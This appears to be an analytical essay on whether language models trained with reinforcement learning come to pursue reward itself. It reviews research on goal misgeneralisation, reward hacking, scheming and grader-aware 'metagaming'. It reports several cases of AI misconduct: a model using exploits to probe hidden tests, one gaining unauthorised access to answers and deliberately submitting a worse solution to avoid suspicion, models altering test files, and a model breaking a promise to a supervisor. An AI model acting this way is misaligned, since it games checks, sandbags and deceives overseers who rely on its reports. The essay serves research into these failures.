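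Other critics say that fitness was never the target of selection. Suppose a breeder who prefers pale moths lets 80% of the pale ones reproduce but only 40% of the dark ones. If all the moths that reproduce have the same number of offspring, the pale moths have twice the fitness of the dark ones. The breeder is selecting for paleness, and the difference in fitness measures how strongly. If the breeder comes to prefer dark moths, the fitness values swap, and it would be odd to say that fitness had been the target all along. On this view, natural selection favoured particular traits, such as a desire for sex and a tendency to care for children, and people still have them. Even the decision to have few children isn't new, since foragers had smaller families than farmers long before modern contraception.

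Some of these critics conclude that evolution is weak evidence that AI systems will keep the goals they are trained for, especially since developers can hold the target constant, whereas in nature it keeps changing. The same reasoning is less reassuring when applied to CoinRun. Training reinforced running to the right because that led to reward, and the agent kept doing it, even though the designers had intended something else.

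*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to a breeder's work rather than to natural selection. A breeder has an outcome in mind and can change the conditions when the animals turn out wrong, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved some of the coins. But a breeder can select only on what the animals do in the situations that arise, and so can miss traits that would show up only in other situations.

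*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* judges the human case by its outcome. It points out that intelligence has enormously increased human fitness, and that there is no record of earlier intelligent species dying out because their intelligence led them to stop reproducing. This is good evidence that pursuing food, sex and status has so far served fitness well. It doesn't show that people aim at fitness, just as a high score in training didn't show that the CoinRun agent aimed at the coin. The lack of recorded extinctions is also weak evidence, because very few species may ever have been that intelligent.

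### How predictable learned goals are

Neither side thinks people can read a system's goal directly from its training objective. *Natural selection vs gradient descent* treats it as obvious that a model trained on a reward won't necessarily have the explicit goal of maximising it, and adds that other examples would show this just as well as evolution does. The two sides disagree about whether developers can predict what the system will pursue instead. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt it. Pope expects the main effect of training to be simple: if a system learns to do something in certain circumstances, it becomes more likely to do similar things in similar circumstances.

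It is hard to predict what an agent will treat as similar to its training goal. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes, although both teams trained the same broad type of network with the same learning algorithm.

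Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape. Twelve agents had a single goal, and the other 96 had two in sequence. They then had each agent choose between the objects in 276 pairs, with 100 attempts at each pair. Training did not require the agents' choices to be consistent across these pairs, but they largely were. The researchers used each agent's choices in some of the pairs to give every object a score. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

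These preferences depended on all of an agent's training. An agent still valued features of its first goal after the second stage, even if the second goal didn't have them. If the goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned to value the other feature of the second goal less.

Brown and Young predict such effects by simulating how training changes a handful of numbers instead of a whole network. In a simplified version, each colour and shape has a value that starts at zero, and s is the sum of the values for the goal's colour and shape. The agent reaches its goal with probability 1/(1 + e^−s), and training raises both values by equal amounts until s is 4, which gives a probability of 98%.

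| Goals in training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Blue cross, then red diamond | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In the third row, the agent already values red when the second stage begins, so it has less to gain from learning about diamonds. It reaches red diamonds, its latest objective, 98% of the time. But if the chance of choosing one object over another depends on the difference between their values, the agent would choose a blue cross over a blue diamond 73% of the time. Reversing the order of training reverses this preference. Brown and Young observed such order effects in their real agents. Their full method also accounts for differences in how noticeable features are and for features the network confuses. It predicted the agents' choices well,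 including for kinds of training sequence they had not used to fit it.

This result partly supports Pope's side, because the learned goals followed regular patterns that a simple model could capture. But the predictions required the agent's full training history and measurements from many similar agents. Brown and Young had 298 agents and knew in advance that colour and shape were the features to consider. Developers of a new, more capable system would have no equally capable earlier systems to measure, and might not know which features it had learned in training.

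## Whether language models trained on reward aim at reward

Brown and Young's agents began training without any preferences, but a language model begins reinforcement learning after it has learned to predict an enormous amount of text. Some of that text explains how developers train AI systems with rewards, so the model could come to aim at the reward itself.

In this stage of training, the model attempts a task, such as writing a program, and a grader scores the attempt. The grader may be a set of automatic tests or a second model that imitates human judgement. In a simple version, the learning rule then changes the weights in proportion to

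(R − b) × ∇ ln p

where R is the attempt's reward, b is the average reward for attempts at the same task, and p is the probability the model gave to the attempt. Suppose that two of eight attempts pass the tests and earn 1, and the others earn 0. The average is 0.25, so training makes each successful attempt more probable with a strength of 0.75 and each failed one less probable with a strength of 0.25. This is true even if one of the successful programs solves the problem and the other just contains the answers that the tests look for.

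Reward hacking means scoring well by means the designers did not intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites several cases. When the evaluation organisation METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out about a hidden set of tests. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". These models behaved in ways that earn reward, but that doesn't settle what they were aiming at.

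### Reward as a cause of habits

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a system trained on reward need not learn to aim at it. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose reward over completing the task if it could have only one.

If a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the computations running at that moment concern rubbish and bins, so training strengthens them. Even if the robot later works out that the button causes the reward, its habits give it no reason to press the button. They may even give it a reason not to, since pressing the button would train it to press buttons and stop collecting rubbish.

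Turner answers the objection that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. In the mazes of Hubinger and colleagues, for example, red things accompanied doors. Some theorems show that certain learning algorithms always converge on the policy with the most reward, but they assume that the agent explores every option, which no real agent does.

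In the comments on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a system that understands the world well will do better by choosing whatever it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should therefore favour pursuing reward over time. Steve Byrnes replied that an agent might come to like completing tasks early on, while this still coincides with getting reward, and then deliberately avoid experiences that would change what it likes. Lukas Finnveden thought this less plausible if reward and task completion always differ slightly. For example, a model trained on human ratings could nearly always do a little better by working out what the rater will like.

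Whether a model learns to aim at reward depends partly on how often passing the tests differs from doing the task properly, and partly on what the model tries during training. Suppose the tests are wrong for 5 tasks in every 100. A model that always does the task properly passes 95, while one that aims to pass the tests could pass all 100. In CoinRun, a difference in 2% of the levels greatly changed the agents' behaviour. But if the model never tries to satisfy a faulty test, training has no rewarded attempt to strengthen.

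After reports of reward hacking became common, people asked Turner whether the reports refuted the essay. Turner replied that "reward hacking" covers two behaviors. One is raising the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the code that calculates it. The other is specification gaming, such as writing the expected answers into a program, and nearly all the observed cases are of this kind. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic tried to lead a model gradually towards changing its own reward function, and the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

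That is good evidence that this model had no strong drive to tamper with its reward. It is weaker evidence about whether a model that leaves the reward code alone still chooses every action for the score it will get. Turner accepts that researchers had no reliable test for this, and that a model's written remarks about "getting high reward" aren't one, because they might just be a loose way of talking about doing well.

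Turner also withdrew a 2022 argument that an agent would form its values before it learned what reward was, much as children grow attached to their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. Language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the first step. Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one spontaneously.

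### A causal graph of what training selects

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) try to put the competing predictions into one framework. They treat a model's decisions as the result of many "cognitive patterns", computations that influence its actions. A pattern has a lot of influence if removing it would change the probabilities of many actions. Training gives a pattern more influence when the actions it causes earn reward.

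Their example is a coding model whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a judge, which is another model. In outline, the causal graph is

actions → tests passed and judge's score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term consequences

To predict how well a motive will survive training, one works out which actions it would lead to and then follows the arrows to see how much those actions increase its own influence on the deployed model. A motive to pass only the correct tests does fairly well, but it loses reward whenever a test is wrong or the judge likes something else. Three kinds of motive lose nothing:

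| Kind of motive | Aim | Why it earns the most reward | Likely behaviour in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Reward, or influence in deployment itself | Training selects for exactly this | Continues to do what would earn reward or keep it in use |
| Scheming | A later consequence, such as long-term power | It has to survive training to achieve its aim | Tries to gain power |
| Patchwork of drives | Several narrower things, such as passing tests and pleasing the judge | Between them the drives cover all the training tasks | Depends on the drives |

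Mallen and Shlegeris use "motive" only to summarise behaviour, and say they aren't claiming that the network contains anything resembling a motive or a belief. Their model, like Wentworth's coherence theorems, therefore concerns only how a system acts.

The three kinds of motive do equally well in training, and so do some variants within each kind. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes models that want reward for the whole episode from models that want the return on their current action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less. When developers give a language model a single reward at the end of a task, as they usually do, both aims lead to the same actions throughout. A third type of model wants to be deployed, whether or not that brings reward.

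Developers could try to separate some of these motives with what Mallen and Shlegeris call honest tests, in which the developers truthfully offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful in a sealed environment. A model that wants reward should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then retrain it. A model that wants to be deployed should refuse, as should a schemer, so refusing doesn't show that a model has the intended motive. The test also doesn't work if the model distrusts the offer.

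### Where the argument relies on optimality

The table lists the motives that would be best if the model understood the consequences of its actions and training continued until it could find no better ones. Mallen and Shlegeris don't think real training reaches that point. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some hacks that would have earned more reward, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned in pretraining. A schemer could also lose reward by mistaking a test for a real opportunity to seize power.

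They therefore compare their model to Bayesian inference. A motive's performance in training serves as the evidence, and everything else that makes the motive more or less likely goes into the prior. As an invented example, suppose that training multiplies the odds of one motive over another by e^(dt), where d is the first motive's advantage in average reward and t is the amount of training. If pretraining makes the intended motive 1,000 times as likely as reward-seeking, and reward-seeking earns 0.05 more per task, the odds become even at t = 138. If the advantage is only 0.01, they become even at t = 691, which may be after training has stopped. If the two motives earn the same reward, the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 however long training lasts, so the prior decides between them.

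The prior is hard to know. A bias towards simplicity would favour a single aim that works everywhere over a patchwork of rules for particular situations, but a bias towards fast computation would favour the patchwork, because following such a rule takes less reasoning than working out each time what will earn reward. Pretraining might favour the intended motive, which developers describe to the model at length. Redwood Research adds that a schemer must keep checking whether reward still serves its real aim. If it always does during training, the check makes no difference and training might remove it, leaving a plain fitness-seeker.

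Nobody has measured how strong these influences are, so anyone who can adjust their assumed strengths after seeing the result can explain almost any motive. Complexity penalties have the same problem.

The graph also omits some causes. Developers test a model before release and change the training if they dislike the results, which can remove obvious reward-seekers but leave schemers that pass the tests. The graph also leaves out the effects of training history. If training penalises a model a few times for a crude hack, the model may never try the subtle version that would have earned reward. Mallen has since said that the most important omission is a system's own reflection on its motives, which might influence them more than anything in the graph. Mallen also expects motives to change after training, as copies of a model exchange information and develop something like a culture.

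### Counting the possible goals

In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the case for expecting schemers. One argument he considered is that many more goals lead to scheming than to high reward without scheming. A model that earns high reward without scheming must want something quite specific, such as the reward or the task itself, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal that getting through training would help it achieve. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer.

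The last step is weak because training doesn't pick goals at random. In modular addition with p = 113, Nanda and colleagues left more than 8,900 pairs out of the training set. Each pair has 113 possible answers, so there are more than 113^8900 ways to fill them in, and only one is right. The network found the right one with weight decay and failed without it, although the count was the same in both cases. Someone who relied on that count would have been certain that the network would fail even with weight decay.

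Carlsmith finds a vaguer version of the argument persuasive: there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious weight unless something rules it out. He doesn't rely on the strict version because training might favour one class of goals. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model that understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than humans.

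Carlsmith also compared two differences that might break the tie. Schemers can have simpler goals, which saves parameters, but they have to do extra reasoning. Suppose 1% of a trillion-parameter model stores 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up a millionth of the model's parameters, so a schemer that doesn't need one saves at most that much. If the extra reasoning takes 10 of at most 10,000 consecutive steps of computation, it uses at least a thousandth of them, a share about a thousand times as large. Carlsmith calls this a toy calculation, and a share of parameters isn't really comparable with a share of computing steps. But it shows that the number of available goals can matter much less than small differences in what each kind of model has to compute.

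### How reward-seeking could spread

A mathematical toy model from 2026 describes how a model might come to reason about reward. In any one training environment, let p be the probability that an attempt includes such reasoning. Let a be the average reward for those attempts and b the average for the rest. The expected reward is

pa + (1 − p)b

Training can increase this in two main ways. It can make reasoning about reward more common, or it can improve the model's ordinary skill at the task, which raises b. If we write p and b as log-odds, the force on each is the slope of the expected reward:

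force on p = p(1 − p)(a − b)

force on b = (1 − p) × b(1 − b)

Suppose that reasoning about reward raises the success rate from b = 0.3 to a = 0.6, but occurs in only a fraction p = 0.01 of attempts. The force on p is about 0.003, while the force on b is about 0.21, which is 70 times as strong. Ordinary skill therefore improves quickly, and once b has caught up with a, training no longer favours reasoning about reward. So in a single environment, a useful strategy can fail to become common because it started out rare.

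Training on many environments can change the outcome. Skill at one task may not help with another, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards might help with all of them. If the habit transfers perfectly and the skills don't transfer at all, the force that training exerts on the habit adds up across environments, and with 70 environments it equals the force on each separate skill. In simulations, reward-seeking needed more environments to take over when the habit was rarer at the start. A model that has learned about graders in pretraining presumably shows the habit more often at the start.

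The toy model simplifies a lot by treating each attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and by assuming that ordinary skill doesn't improve reward-seeking attempts. Arithmetic also helps with many tasks, so transfer isn't unique to reward-seeking. But researchers could measure the toy model's quantities in small language models. The theory also explains reward-seeking by the speed of learning, so reward-seeking could arise even where ordinary skill would eventually have earned just as much reward.

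### Reasoning about graders during o3's training

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, looked for "metagaming" in OpenAI's model o3. They use the word for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. They examined checkpoints from reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. As training progressed, metagaming became more common on both ability tests and alignment tests. The share of alignment-test answers in which the model's written reasoning identified the situation as an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks.

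Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose on a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed. Behaviour didn't always change as metagaming increased. On a test that gives a model a reason to hide power-seeking answers from a safety board, o3 considered more and more possibilities about what would earn reward, but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the beginning.

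Later training makes the reasoning harder to interpret. On a test that puts the model under pressure to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7% between the last of these checkpoints and the released o3. The model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

Højmark and colleagues designed an experiment that doesn't depend on what the model writes. They wanted to know whether its behaviour would change if it had different information about what the grader rewards. Putting this information in the prompt might only make the model suspect a test, so they fine-tuned it on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts instead. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers one style of code and that another authority prefers the opposite style. A second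 copy learned the reverse. The measure is

gap = (rate of the style when the grader prefers it) − (rate when the other authority prefers it)

The test must name a second authority. In early trials without one, models inferred that users or developers would also like any style the grader liked, so they could have been following the grader only to serve those people.

They repeated this for three points of coding style and every pairing of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law), which required 36 fine-tuned models for each of four checkpoints. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while the balance between the other three authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but the results on the other two were mixed.

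A further experiment used honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

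Swapping the two preferences changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it received any documents, so the documents did not cause its dishonesty. However, documents that described the grader as rewarding honesty could make it honest.

These results go beyond specification gaming in Turner's sense, because the model followed the grader even when this conflicted with what it had learned about its developers' wishes. But they don't show that the model valued reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues count any sensitivity to the grader as reward-seeking, even if it serves some further aim, as it would in a schemer. They also studied only one training run, mostly with short programming tasks.

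To check the method, they trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most cases, but on three of four tests the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. They also tested models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until the models learned to alter the test files. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points on one question of style. In another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so at least in gpt-oss-120b, training on a particular hack seems to have produced a much broader tendency to follow the grader.

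Højmark and colleagues also summarise some evidence from inside models, drawn from Anthropic's reports. A monitor that reads activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers pushed the activations away from the direction that represents the grader. The model's behaviour changed and it received less reward in training, so the network uses this representation.

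### Giving permission to hack

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models rewarded for the same hacks can turn out differently, which suggests that reward alone does not determine a model's motives. A model that learned to hack its coding tasks also became misaligned in situations unrelated to coding. When the researchers told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, it showed less of this wider misalignment, even though hacking still earned reward.

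In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) studied the same technique in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate given answers. To stop a model from learning to cheat on tests, they changed the training prompts to ask for code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs. The model learned less of the unwanted behaviour and kept most of the intended abilities. Prompts that brought out more cheating before fine-tuning were better at preventing it afterwards.

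One explanation, from Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, is that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, because it can't predict what a person or a fictional villain will write next without some model of them. Later training changes which of these characters the assistant is likely to be. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would answer that way.

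Some invented numbers show how strong the effect could be. Suppose the assistant has a 1% probability of being malicious and is otherwise well-meaning. A malicious assistant inserts a security flaw half the time when asked for ordinary code, and a well-meaning one does so by mistake 1% of the time. One flawed program raises the probability of malice from 1% to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the prompt asks for flawed code and both characters would supply it 90% of the time, a flawed program provides no evidence of malice and the probability stays at 1%. *The persona selection model* describes this pattern. Models trained to write insecure code that the prompt hadn't requested started to express a wish to harm people, but models trained on the same code with a prompt that requested it did not.

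Mallen and Shlegeris explain the technique differently. If the instructions forbid hacking but hacking earns reward, training works against the motive to follow instructions. Changing the instructions to permit hacking removes the conflict, so a model that follows instructions can earn as much as one that seeks reward. Both explanations predict that permitting hacking will help. Their predictions may diverge as developers use more reinforcement learning, because selection for reward should gradually outweigh whatever motives pretraining made likely, unless those motives earn just as much reward. *The persona selection model* leaves open whether models will remain like characters as this training grows.

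The persona view is compatible with reward-seeking, because people have written a lot about AI systems that do anything for reward, and a model can learn that character from its pretraining text. Turner now gives this as one reason to take reward-seeking more seriously. But a model can learn to think about graders without taking on a malicious persona. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no sign of such a persona in o3's reasoning, and no misbehaviour on some of the tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used. However, successful reward hacking was rare in the part of o3's training they examined, so their result doesn't contradict the Anthropic experiment.

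Permission is only a partial remedy, since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models treated this way can still misbehave when the context contains certain triggers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a related method applied earlier in training. After fine-tuning on risky advice, models gave misaligned answers 21% of the time with the method and 49% without it. On topics further from the training data, the rates were 17% and 41%. Inoculation prompting did better on the first measure and about equally well on the second.

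### Behaviour, motive and belief

Reward is a fairly good guide to how a model will behave on tasks like those it trained on, provided that the model has tried the behaviour and the grader scores it differently from the alternatives. It is a worse guide to whether the model will find the highest-scoring behaviour, because training can't strengthen a hack that the model never attempts. The model's behaviour when the grader is absent, or rewards something its developers don't want, depends on its motive. Reward does little to determine that motive, since training on the same rewarded hacks had different effects under different instructions.

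Even when reward clearly caused a change in behaviour, it may not have changed the motive. Suppose a model wants to do what its developers intend, and loses reward because it refuses to hard-code the expected answer to pass a faulty test. Training might make it care about passing tests by any means. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that training might instead make it believe that its developers want hard-coded answers. Both models would write the same code for the rest of training. If the developers then convinced both models that hard-coding was unwanted, the one with the false belief should stop and the other should continue.
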